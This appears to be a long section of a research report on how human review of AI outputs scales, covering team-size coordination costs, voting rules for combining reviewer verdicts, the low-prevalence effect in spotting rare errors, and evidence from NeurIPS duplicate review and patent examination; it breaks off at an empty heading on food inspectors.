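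Passing work between people takes time, and AI can change how often this happens. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds on Becker and Murphy's trade-off. In one example, AI finds data, analyses it and drafts a report, and a person checks only the report. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking the report takes the same effort however many steps the AI performed, so a firm may give the AI another step even if a person would do it better. There are then fewer reviews, but each has to catch errors from more steps. The assumption about effort is doubtful if the AI chose the wrong data, because the report may look sound to anyone who doesn't open the data.

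### Whether output peaks as a team grows

A formula from computing turns these costs into a curve. Holtman and Gunther (2008), in *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability*, write the throughput of a system with N processors or users, relative to its throughput with one, as

C(N) = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

The α term represents waiting for a shared resource, and the β term represents the work of keeping separate copies of data consistent. If both are zero, throughput grows in proportion to N. If only α is positive, it levels off at 1/α. When β is positive too, throughput peaks at

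N = √((1 − α)/β)

and then falls. Holtman and Gunther fitted the formula to a web server and obtained values of about 0.18 for α and 0.00047 for β. Those values put the peak at about 42 users, when the server handled roughly 4.5 times as much work as with one.

For a review team, α could represent waiting for the one policy lead who rules on difficult cases, and β the effort of keeping everyone's reading of the rules consistent. If α is 0.02 and β is 0.0005, 20 reviewers do the work of 12.7 people working alone. Output peaks at 44 reviewers, who do the work of 15.7, and falls to 13.9 with 80 reviewers. Halving β moves the peak to 63 reviewers, because the team size at the peak is inversely proportional to the square root of β.

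Holtman and Gunther note the similarity to Brooks's law, with N as people instead of processors. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) also considers the formula for groups of robots. No one seems to have published a fit to a review team. A good fit would require throughput figures for several team sizes, with the same mix of items and depth of review at each. The β term also counts every pair of people, so it probably overstates the time that a team with a hierarchy loses to coordination. The formula is a useful reminder that adding people can reduce a team's output, but it gives no reason to expect the decline at any particular size.

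AI may raise coordination costs even if the number of people stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models people who each work with AI agents on a shared task. The model combines Brooks's pairwise cost with the cost of fitting everyone's output together, which grows as the agents get faster. This integration cost matters most in software, where changes that look fine separately can conflict.

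Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about whether output per person falls as open-source software teams grow. *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) compared the number of changes submitted in five-day periods with the number of active developers. On average, output was proportional to the number of developers raised to the power 4/3, so twice as many developers produced about two and a half times as much. Ingo Scholtes and colleagues then examined 58 projects with more than 50 contributors each and found that larger teams produced less per person. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) reports that one of the Scholtes team's estimates implied that doubling the team would reduce changes per active developer by about 15%, but that team size explained only 16% of the variation.

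Maillart and Sornette attributed much of the conflict to the choice of projects. The advantage of size faded beyond 30 to 50 active developers, and Scholtes's group had studied only large projects. In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) tested this by applying both methods to both sets of projects. The method mattered more than the sample: 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects showed increasing returns under Sornette's method, and 130 of the 159 Sornette projects they could trace showed diminishing returns under Scholtes's.

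Gut and Goldman found a likely bias in each method. Sornette's group appears to have excluded periods without a statistically significant relationship between team size and output, which removed many periods when extra developers made little difference. Scholtes's group included the first days of each project, when a few founders may upload code they wrote earlier, and this makes small teams look unusually productive. After adjustments for both biases, Sornette's method still showed increasing returns in about 85% of projects and Scholtes's in about 37%.

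Neither result applies easily to review. One explanation Sornette and colleagues offer for increasing returns is that a larger group is more likely to include an exceptionally prolific developer. A moderator who judges a steady stream of five-minute items has much less room to outproduce colleagues. Both research teams also measured how much code people changed, not how good the changes were.

### Combining two or three verdicts

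In the 1980s the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared ways of combining the judgments of fallible screeners. A project needs every screener's approval when they are arranged in series, but only one approval when they are arranged in parallel. The series arrangement lets through fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. Which arrangement is better depends on how common bad projects are and on the cost of each kind of mistake.

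When reviewers work in series, an output passes only if all of them approve it. A rule requiring two approvals for a pull request works this way. An appeal against a ban is closer to the parallel arrangement, because the user keeps the account if either the first reviewer or the appeal reviewer clears it.

Suppose a team reviews 10,000 items, of which 100 are bad. Each reader catches 80% of the bad items and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, and the readers' errors are independent. A single reader misses 20 bad items and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 good ones. If two readers review every item and either can flag it, they miss only 4 bad items, because both miss a given bad item with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But they wrongly flag about 965 good items, because at least one of them flags a given good item with probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975.

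| Rule for flagging an item | Bad items missed | Good items flagged | Reads needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader objects | 20 | 495 | 10,000 |
| Either of two objects | 4 | 965 | 19,425 |
| Both of two object | 36 | 25 | 10,575 |
| At least two of three object | 10 | 72 | 20,973 |

The last column assumes that a later reader sees an item only if the result is still undecided. If both readers must object, for example, the second reads only the 575 items that the first flagged. This rule adds little reading, but the second reader can't catch anything the first missed. With a majority of three, the third reader sees only the roughly 970 items on which the first two disagree. A majority therefore requires little more work than two full readings and improves on a single reader in both respects.

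Letting either of two readers flag an item catches 16 more bad items than a single reader does, but requires 9,425 more reads. That is about 590 reads per additional bad item, or 49 hours at five minutes each. If 10% of the items were bad, it would take only about 55 reads. Second readings are therefore much more efficient after triage has concentrated the bad items.

Compared with a single reader, the "either" rule avoids 16 misses but adds 470 false alarms, and the "both" rule does the reverse. Leaving aside the time spent reading, "either" is better than one reader if a miss does more than about 29 times as much harm as a false alarm, and "both" is better if a miss does less harm than that. A company might reasonably use "either" for instructions that could help someone make a weapon and "both" for mild insults.

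### Shared error and the effective number of readers

All these figures hold only if the readers' errors are independent. If their errors on bad items have a correlation of 0.3, two readers both miss 8.8% of bad items, so the "either" rule misses about 9 instead of 4. If the same correlation holds on good items, the "both" rule wrongly flags about 166 of them instead of 25.

For ratings on a scale, a team can average the scores. If n readers have equally variable errors and each pair's errors have correlation r, their average is as precise as that of

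n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent readers. With r = 0.3, five readers count as about 2.3, ten as 2.7 and a hundred as less than 3.3. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 3.33. If the company could reduce r to 0.15, five readers would count as 3.1, and it would take 35 readers to match that at the old correlation.

Here r is the correlation between the readers' errors, not their scores, which would be correlated anyway because some answers are better than others. The formula also leaves out any bias that is the same on every item. If all the readers score answers one point too high, averaging doesn't correct it. A company can't estimate r from ordinary agreement figures, because the estimate requires items with known answers. Suppose two readers each miss 20 of the same 100 seeded bad items. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about four of the same items.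 If they both miss nine, r is about 0.3.

Some items are hard for everyone, like the lookalike photographs in the face-recognition study. Reviewers also share errors because of how the company organises their work. Suppose a guideline tells moderators to ignore song lyrics, and 10 of the 100 bad items are threats written as lyrics. Every moderator who follows the guideline passes all 10. If each reader independently catches 80 of the other 90, the "either" rule misses about 11 bad items instead of 4, and adding more readers who follow the guideline cannot bring the total below 10.

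Reviewers can make the same mistake if they all train on the same examples and those examples leave out a kind of violation. An interface that shows only the last few messages of a conversation can also cause shared mistakes, since no reviewer will recognise a threat that depends on an earlier message. An AI assistant that summarises each item or suggests a verdict can mislead several reviewers in the same way, especially if they read its suggestion before forming their own view. The risk is greater if the assistant is built on the model under review, because both may lack the same knowledge.

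Adding readers does little to fix these errors, while correcting the guideline or the interface helps every reader at once. Experts who look for violations outside the current rules can find these flaws, and so can readers who work without the assistant.

The measures that make a large team consistent can also increase shared error. Under Brooks's system of circulated answers, one mistaken ruling about a moderation policy would reach every reviewer within a week. Without the system, reviewers might have disagreed about the case, which could have led someone to check it again. A company can keep the common rules and still have second readers work without seeing the first verdict, or give them a different AI assistant. Readers will then probably agree less often, even if their combined verdicts become more accurate.

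## Experiments on team size, repeated labels and reviewer attention

Theory does not settle whether a growing team gains more from working together than it loses to coordination and reduced effort. Experimenters can test this by giving teams of different sizes the same job. Other experiments measure how many readers an item needs and how well a reader notices rare errors, though most of these experiments last an hour or less.

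### Teams of one to 32 people

In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) had online workers map the damage from a typhoon that struck the Philippines in December 2012. They randomly assigned people to teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, and ended up with 47 teams and 258 participants. Every team received the same 1,567 tweets and had an hour to find reports of damage, classify each event and place it on a map. Members could correct one another's entries and open chat rooms, but nobody told them how to organise the work.

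The researchers scored each map from 0 to 1 using F1, which combines the share of a team's reported events that were genuine with the share of all genuine events that the team found. A poor result on either lowers the score. The researchers compiled the list of 49 genuine events by checking every event that any team reported, so an event that every team missed didn't lower anyone's score.

Larger teams made better maps, but each member contributed less. People in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone, as measured by the number and type of actions they took. At that rate, 32 people supply about as much effort as 22 independent workers. Team members also shifted towards easier work. Time spent classifying events fell by roughly half, while time spent filtering out irrelevant tweets, which can take a single click, rose by a similar proportion. Effort fell even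 though pay depended partly on each person's own active time and people knew that the researchers were monitoring it.

Mao and colleagues estimated what coordination added by combining the maps of randomly chosen people who had worked alone and comparing these pools with real teams of the same size. Small pools generally beat small teams, as one would expect if people make less effort in groups. With 16 or more people, real teams did better than pools, averaging 0.535 against 0.348. The pools found more of the genuine events, but each extra person also added mistakes that nobody removed, whereas members of a real team could merge conflicting reports and correct errors.

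Some of the teams' advantage may come from the crude way the researchers pooled individual work. They put every report into the combined map, much like a rule that lets any one of several readers flag an item. Requiring two people to report an event might have removed many of the mistakes. The result is good evidence that people who correct one another do better than people whose work is simply added together, but it doesn't show how such a team would compare with independent reviewers and a sensible voting rule.

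Coordination also helps more in crisis mapping than in most review. Many tweets describe the same flooded road, so mappers need to know what their colleagues have already entered. The loss of effort could carry over to review more easily than the gains from coordination, especially where reviewers choose their own items.

Many people in the larger teams complained that there were too many others to coordinate, yet output had not peaked at 32 members. The signs of diminishing returns were not statistically significant, and only four teams were that large. Even a precise result would describe only one team in one workspace. An organisation of thousands consists of many such teams, and much of its coordination cost comes from handovers between sites, layers of management and rules that have to reach everyone, none of which existed in the experiment.

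### How many non-experts match one expert

A company can combine the answers of reviewers who work separately. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues tested this on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They bought ten non-expert labels per item for five language tasks that experts had already labelled. In one task, people rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. The researchers measured how closely the average non-expert rating correlated with the experts' ratings, and compared this with how closely a single expert's ratings correlated with those of the other experts.

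| Rating | One expert's correlation | Ten non-experts' correlation | Non-experts needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.58 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.65 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Positive or negative | 0.76 | 0.84 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.63 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.46 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.71 | 0.69 | more than 10 |

On average, it took four non-experts to match an expert, but the number varied widely between tasks. Two were enough for anger, partly because the experts themselves disagreed about it and so were easier to match. Experts agreed most about fear, and ten non-experts fell just short of matching them. When readers share errors, each further label adds less than the one before, as the formula for the effective number of readers implies.

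Experts can also be wrong, so matching their answers is not the same as being right. In another task, non-experts chose which sense of "president" a passage used. The majority of ten non-experts disagreed with the experts' answer on only one of 177 passages, and there the experts' answer turned out to be wrong. Non-experts did less well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their majority answer was right 89.7% of the time, while earlier studies had found 91% to 96% agreement among experts.

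Snow and colleagues paid $25.82 for all 21,690 labels, so ten non-expert labels cost far less than one from an expert. The questions were short, and most adults could answer them, as language models now can. People who review AI output today often face longer and more technical material, and ten readers may all lack the same knowledge needed to judge it.

### When another label is worth buying

In the same year, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis studied in *Get Another Label?* whether someone building a training set should spend the next dollar on a second label for an item that already has one or on a first label for a new item.

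Whether repeated labels are worth buying depends heavily on what an item costs before anyone labels it. Suppose a label costs $1 and is right 80% of the time, so that a majority of three independent labels is right about 90% of the time. If the items are free, $3,000 buys single labels for 3,000 items or triple labels for 1,000, so triple labelling means two-thirds fewer items. If each item costs $10 to collect, $13,000 buys about 1,180 items with one label or 1,000 with three. Triple labelling then means only 15% fewer items, and it roughly halves the error rate. When items cost money, even labelling every item several times can therefore be worthwhile.

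Choosing which items to relabel generally works even better. The method in *Get Another Label?* combines several measures of uncertainty to find the items whose labels most need improvement. A company that calls in a third reader only when the first two disagree uses a simple version of the same idea, but it will never recheck an item on which both made the same mistake.

Extra labels help a majority vote only if each reader is more likely to be right than wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides data showing how much this matters when people check AI answers. Its 2,784 participants each looked at ten tables from company reports. For each table, they had to accept or reject a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures by hand to control the errors, which they modelled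 on mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table.

Participants caught 82% of errors involving wrong digits and about 77% of those involving figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a rule for what counts as a valid figure, even though the rules appeared on every screen. Some of this gap may reflect the particular tables, since there were at most seven wrong figures, spread over four kinds of error.

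Beck and colleagues did not combine verdicts, but it is easy to work out what voting would do if each vote came from a randomly chosen participant:

| Type of error | Caught by one reviewer | Caught by a majority of three | Caught by a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| Broken rule | 31% | 23% | 18% |

Adding more votes therefore makes the team better at catching slips and worse at catching rule violations. If any one of five reviewers could reject a figure, the team would catch 84% of the rule violations, but it would also reject many correct figures that look wrong. One table in the experiment had a figure that only someone familiar with a technical distinction would recognise as correct, and only 21% of participants accepted it. At least one of five such reviewers would almost certainly reject it. When judging a figure depends on knowing a rule, one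 reviewer who knows it is more useful than any number who don't.

### Why rare errors escape

Errors are common in many of these experiments. Four of the last seven figures each participant saw in *Bias in the Loop* were wrong. Reviewers of a good AI system, by contrast, may read a hundred sound outputs for every bad one, and people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

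In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured the low prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Their participants missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the images and 30% of targets that appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). In another of Wolfe's experiments, which he describes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when there were 20 in 40 bags and about 40% when the same 20 were in 1,000 bags.

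Professionals doing their normal jobs seem to have the same difficulty. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the workload of 14 radiologists at a large hospital over nine months. Even with the extra cases, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers. The 14 radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in normal work, while the six missed an average of 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six.

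The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study and that no patient's treatment depended on it, so they may have flagged doubtful cases more freely there. Their false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, though chance could explain the difference. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the misses, since people should try harder when they think a patient is waiting for the result.

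How often each kind of target appears may matter as well as how often targets appear overall. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise. If the pattern holds for AI review, a moderator who regularly sees insults could be good at catching them but still overlook a kind of threat that comes up twice a year.

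Researchers have several explanations for why people miss rare targets, and all may be partly right. A searcher who rarely finds anything may stop looking sooner or demand stronger evidence before reporting a target. Demanding stronger evidence is often sensible, because a doubtful sign is more likely to be a false alarm when real targets are rare. People may also press the "nothing here" button out of habit and realise their mistake too late. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention.

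A better model can therefore lower the share of errors that reviewers catch, even if its remaining errors are no harder to spot than before, unlike the lookalikes in the face-recognition study. Suppose reviewers miss 12% of errors when half of all outputs are bad and 30% when 1% are, as in the mammogram study. Out of 10,000 outputs, the worse model would make 5,000 errors, of which 600 would escape review, and the better model would make 100, of which 30 would escape. The better model is still clearly preferable, but its errors are 50 times rarer before review and only 20 times rarer after it.

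Triage can help by making bad items more common in the queue. If software reduces 10,000 outputs with 100 bad ones to 500 outputs with 80 bad ones, prevalence rises from 1% to 16%. Reviewers should then catch more of those 80, although they will never see the other 20.

Most of this evidence comes from images. A code reviewer has to understand a change as well as look through it, so the effect could be larger or smaller in code review than for luggage scans or mammograms.

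### Attempts to keep reviewers alert

The low-prevalence effect has proved hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts. Showing people which parts of an image they hadn't yet looked at made no difference, and neither did splitting each image into two simpler ones or forcing a delay before people could answer. Filming people improved their overall performance but did not reduce the effect. Studies in which two people searched the same images have had mixed results.

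In one experiment, researchers eliminated the effect by asking people to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. With this method people pick an item in every image, so someone still has to decide whether each one is a target. When another team added that decision as a second step, the effect came back.

Wolfe's group had more success with bursts of common targets, followed by feedback on whether people had answered correctly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one of the group's seven changes that improved the detection of rare targets, but it also increased false alarms.

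Becker and colleagues tested whether seeded items work as well when spread through a task as when shown in a single burst. They had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls in 250 real images, 10% of which contained a T. One group saw 50 extra images with a T scattered among the real ones, and was shown the answer after each extra one. The other group saw 50 extra images in a single burst, half of them with a T. Both methods raised the catch rate on the real images by similar amounts, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. People also took about 8% longer to decide that an image had no T.

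In a second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the seeds contained each letter. The more often a letter appeared among the seeds, the more the seeds helped people find it in the real images. Eye tracking suggested that seeds drew people's attention to shapes like the ones they had recently seen, without making them inspect more of each image. Seeding a moderation queue with known scams may therefore do little to help reviewers detect threats.

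Seeding at this level also adds a lot of review work. The 50 scattered seeds raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%. In a queue where 1% of outputs are bad, a company would have to add 320 seeded bad items to every 1,000 real ones to reach 25%. Using fewer seeds might help, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

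Using seeds to measure reviewers conflicts with using them to keep reviewers alert. Seeds that measure normal performance have to be rare, or they change the performance. Evans and colleagues showed each radiologist only about eight in nine months, far too few to score an individual. Improving attention takes frequent seeds, and the resulting catch rate applies only while the company keeps adding them. A one-off test in which half the items are bad is a worse measure. In the mammogram study, it would have given a catch rate of 88%, when the rate in normal work was 70%.

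### When people check or use AI answers

Beck and colleagues also tested whether the design of the task affects how carefully people check AI answers. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was similar, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. A review form that requires written reasons for a rejection but only a click for an approval could have the same effect. Where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, this makes the review worse even if accuracy stays the same.

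Two other changes had no clear effect. The researchers made the first three figures either all correct or all incorrect to see whether an early impression would affect later judgments, but people judged the remaining seven about equally well in both cases. Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but they were no more accurate than the rest. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, and it couldn't correct a misunderstanding of a rule.

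People's attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about them a week earlier. Those who liked AI and automation accepted more of the wrong figures. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they rejected more of the correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between the groups may explain the result.

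Reviewers who can change an answer may also make it worse. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work alone or with one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. Experienced people in each field graded the work from 0 to 7. On tasks that mainly involved analysis and writing, the average grade was 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it.

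Merali then collected answers that the models produced without human help and had them graded in the same way. Their scores rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, and the best models averaged more than 6. But people who worked with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used. They scored higher than the weakest models did alone, which was between 3.3 and 3.7, but lower than the strongest models did alone.

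This difference is probably more than noise. For people with AI, the estimated change per tenfold increase in computing power was −0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.33 to 0.27, which excludes the 0.51-point gain for the models alone. However, only 167 people used AI on these tasks.

The cause is less certain. Merali suggests that people bring a strong answer down towards their own level. But participants worked with a chatbot and did not receive a finished answer to edit, so some may have asked for help with only part of the task and never seen the model's best work. The AI-only answers were also collected separately, so the study did not randomly assign tasks to people or to models alone. Participants earned a $15 bonus for a grade of 5 or more, which gave many of them a reason to submit a strong model's answer unchanged if they could tell it was better than their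 own.

One task in the experiment was a review. A manager received an analyst's report on whether a textile company should expand into Greece, suspected that AI had written it, and had to correct its figures against two long International Monetary Fund documents. Merali grouped this task with others that required several steps or tools. On these tasks, access to AI raised grades by 0.27 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The chatbots had little access to tools, so current AI agents might help much more.

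Each year of model progress cut the time people spent per task by about 8%, so a company could see its throughput rise after an upgrade while the quality of the finished work stayed the same. To test whether its reviewers are the reason quality didn't improve, the company could randomly assign AI answers to two groups of reviewers, one that may rewrite the answers and one that may only approve them or point to a specific error. Experts would then grade both sets without knowing which was which.

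### Months of work, turnover and changing rules

Beck's participants spent about nine minutes on their ten tables. At the pace they reached by the end, a reviewer would check 450 tables in a six-hour day. Early impressions of the AI had no effect over ten answers, but a reviewer who has approved several thousand good answers may have learned to trust it. A short experiment could even show an effect in the wrong direction. In the hospital that Kc and Terwiesch studied, staff sped up when they were briefly busy and slowed down after a week of overload.

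The mammogram study covered nine months of real work, but its radiologists were specialists with five to 30 years of experience. In Mao's experiment, everyone started within minutes of one another and left after an hour. A working team includes people who are still learning, and it loses knowledge when experienced members leave. Experimenters could test the effect of this turnover by replacing a few members of each team every day for several weeks, but the largest teams would need hundreds of recruits.

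Rule changes would be easier to study in a real company. The emissions rules in *Bias in the Loop* never changed, and people still missed 69% of the errors that violated them. When a rule changes, moderators also have to stop applying the old one. A company could introduce a new rule to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others and add seeded items whose correct verdict differs under the old and new rules. It could then measure how long reviewers keep applying the old rule and whether large teams take longer to switch than small ones.

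## Does consistency fall as a review body grows? Evidence from duplicate review

An hour-long experiment can't show what happens when a review body adds thousands of members over several years. Academic conferences offer better evidence, because the largest have grown very quickly and NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice tested its consistency. It used duplicate review, in which the organisers send the same case to two independent panels and count how often the verdicts differ. The test measures consistency rather than accuracy, because nobody knows which verdict is right.

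### The NeurIPS experiments

In 2014 the programme chairs, who oversee the selection of papers, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random. They split the reviewers randomly into two committees, and both committees reviewed every chosen paper. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, who were the chairs that year, report the verdicts on the 166 papers that completed the process:

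| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%.

By 2021 submissions had grown more than fivefold, to 9,122, and the number of reviewers had grown from 1,474 to over 8,000. That year's chairs repeated the experiment without telling the committees, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%.

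Like Cohen's kappa, this comparison uses chance as the baseline. If each 2021 committee had accepted papers at random at the average rate of 22.7%, the two would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of papers. The equivalent figure for 2014 is 37.5%. The real committees disagreed on 31% fewer papers than chance would predict in 2014 and 35% fewer in 2021. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

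Disagreement in NeurIPS reviews did not clearly rise between the two experiments despite a fivefold increase in size, although many researchers believed that growth had made the reviews noisier. This suggests that size alone does not destroy consistency. However, the 2014 sample is too small to rule out a modest change. Allowing for chance in both samples, the true rate of disagreement could have fallen by about ten percentage points or risen by about four.

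The comparison also depends on how withdrawn papers are counted. In 2021 authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreements. Without them, disagreement is 26.6%, slightly above the 2014 rate but still about 31% below chance. Some authors also replied in detail only to the committee that had scored their paper higher, which may have pushed the verdicts further apart.

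Much of the disagreement concerned papers near the cutoff. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs whose committees had disagreed to look at each other's reviews. In 48% of responses, the chair said the paper could have gone either way. The chair stood by the original decision in 45% and sided with the other committee in 7%. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in the 2014 scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share.

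The experiments are limited evidence about the review of AI outputs, because a conference accepts about a quarter of its papers and judges them partly on how new and interesting they are, whereas a moderator applies a written rule and could allow or remove every item. The NeurIPS ethics flag, which reviewers could use to refer a paper for a separate ethics review, is closer to moderation. In 2021 one committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22. They agreed on whether to flag about 96% of the duplicated papers, but both flagged only three of the 42 that either flagged.

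### Why growth did not overload reviewers

NeurIPS grew without giving each reviewer much more to do. It had about 1.1 submissions per reviewer in both 2014 and 2021, and still had about 1.1 in 2025, when 20,518 reviewers handled 21,575 submissions (*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, NeurIPS, 2025). The experiments therefore test the effect of a larger review body rather than overworked reviewers.

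Coordination also seems to have grown roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Each paper has an area chair, who manages its reviews and recommends a decision. There was one area chair for about every 11 reviewers in 2021 and one for about every 12 in 2025. A reviewer deals with a few colleagues and one chair per paper no matter how large the conference is, so the pairwise growth Brooks described doesn't apply.

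The 2025 chairs nevertheless say that scale makes reviewing noisier. They had to recruit less experienced reviewers, and existing reviewers lacked expertise in new topics. To compensate, the chairs calibrated decisions, which included checking papers whose outcome didn't match their scores and looking for agreement between area chairs and senior area chairs. Some of the effect of growth may therefore appear as extra work for chairs instead of inconsistent decisions.

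Conferences can keep up this way because every paper has authors, and many of them can review. Producing more AI outputs doesn't add reviewers, so a company that doubles its AI output with the same staff doubles the review load per person, an increase NeurIPS avoided.

### The estimate for ICLR, 2017–2025

The duplicate reviews at NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021 are still the only direct measurements of this kind. Huang tried to extend them in *The Review Lottery* (October 2026) by estimating disagreement from public scores at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Submissions to ICLR rose about 24-fold, from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025.

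Huang first used a statistical model to separate differences between papers from differences between reviewers of the same paper. A second model, fitted to past decisions, predicted whether ICLR would accept a paper with given scores. Huang then simulated two new committees for each paper and counted how often their decisions differed.

Disagreement stayed between about 20% and 25% with the number of reviewers ICLR actually used each year. It rose by 0.25 percentage points a year, but the trend is not statistically significant (p = 0.38). ICLR moved from about three reviewers per paper to about four in 2021, which complicates the comparison because the extra reviewer lowered disagreement by about 2.4 points.

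When Huang kept the panel at two reviewers for the whole period, disagreement rose from 23.0% to 30.3%, or by 0.62 percentage points a year (p = 0.017). On this evidence, growth may have made ICLR less consistent, and a one-third increase in reading per paper may have masked the change.

Withdrawals explain much of the rise. They rose from zero in the 2017 data to 25.3% of papers in 2025, and the withdrawn papers had lower scores on average. Two committees would both have rejected most of them, so removing them leaves a larger share of borderline papers. When Huang put the withdrawn papers back into the simulation, the increase fell to 0.21 points a year (p = 0.39), and it disappeared when 2017 was left out.

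The estimate also failed one of its checks. With four reviewers per paper, which Huang believes was usual at NeurIPS in 2021, the model predicted 21.9% disagreement, but disagreement in the experiment was 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers. With three reviewers, the model predicted 24.0%, close enough to the experimental result that chance could explain the difference.

One likely reason for the gap is that Huang's data contain only the final scores, which reviewers could change after discussing the paper. Members of a committee may move towards one another, and the model then wrongly counts their agreement as evidence about the paper. On 24 of the duplicated NeurIPS papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. A review team can make the same mistake if it measures agreement after its members have talked. Randomness in the chairs' decisions could also explain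 the gap, since adding it to the model raised the prediction to 25.7%.

With only nine yearly figures, a trend can be detected reliably only if it is at least about 0.6 points a year, or roughly five points over the period. Huang also registered the analysis plan after fitting the models. The finding is therefore weak evidence of stability, though it does count against a dramatic decline. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) takes the opposite view. Its model assumes that noise rises with reviewers' workload, and it presents estimates from the same nine years of ICLR as support.

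### Less time per patent

There is stronger evidence that reviewers make different decisions when they have less time. The patent research Naito cites is Frakes and Wasserman's *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014). Promotion at the US patent office cuts the hours allowed per application, so they could compare the same examiner's work before and after a promotion.

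Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take a long time to prepare. Wasserman's *Responses to Questions for the Record*, written for the US Senate Judiciary Committee, reports that an examiner's grant rate is 13% to 29% higher at grade 14 than at grade 7. The data covered 1.4 million applications, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), which also reports the researchers' estimate that doubling examination time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. That estimate is less certain because it extends the results to a change the office hasn't tried.

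Frakes and Wasserman found that the additional patents that promoted examiners granted were of below-average quality. This suggests that the examiners' greater experience didn't make up for the lost hours or justify granting more patents.

A duplicate-review study that reported only raw disagreement could make rushed reviewers look more consistent than careful ones. As Frakes and Wasserman explain, the law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements, so the examiner has to find a reason to refuse it. An examiner who runs out of time is therefore likely to grant the patent. Rushed reviewers may agree more often because two people who approve nearly everything seldom disagree.

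Patents resemble AI-written code fairly closely. Both are long and technical, their faults can stay hidden for years, and approving them is often easier than writing a well-argued rejection. The match isn't exact, because examiners spend 19 hours on an average application. Evidence from patents applies less well to comparing two chatbot answers, since neither answer is the default.

### Peer review among food inspectors

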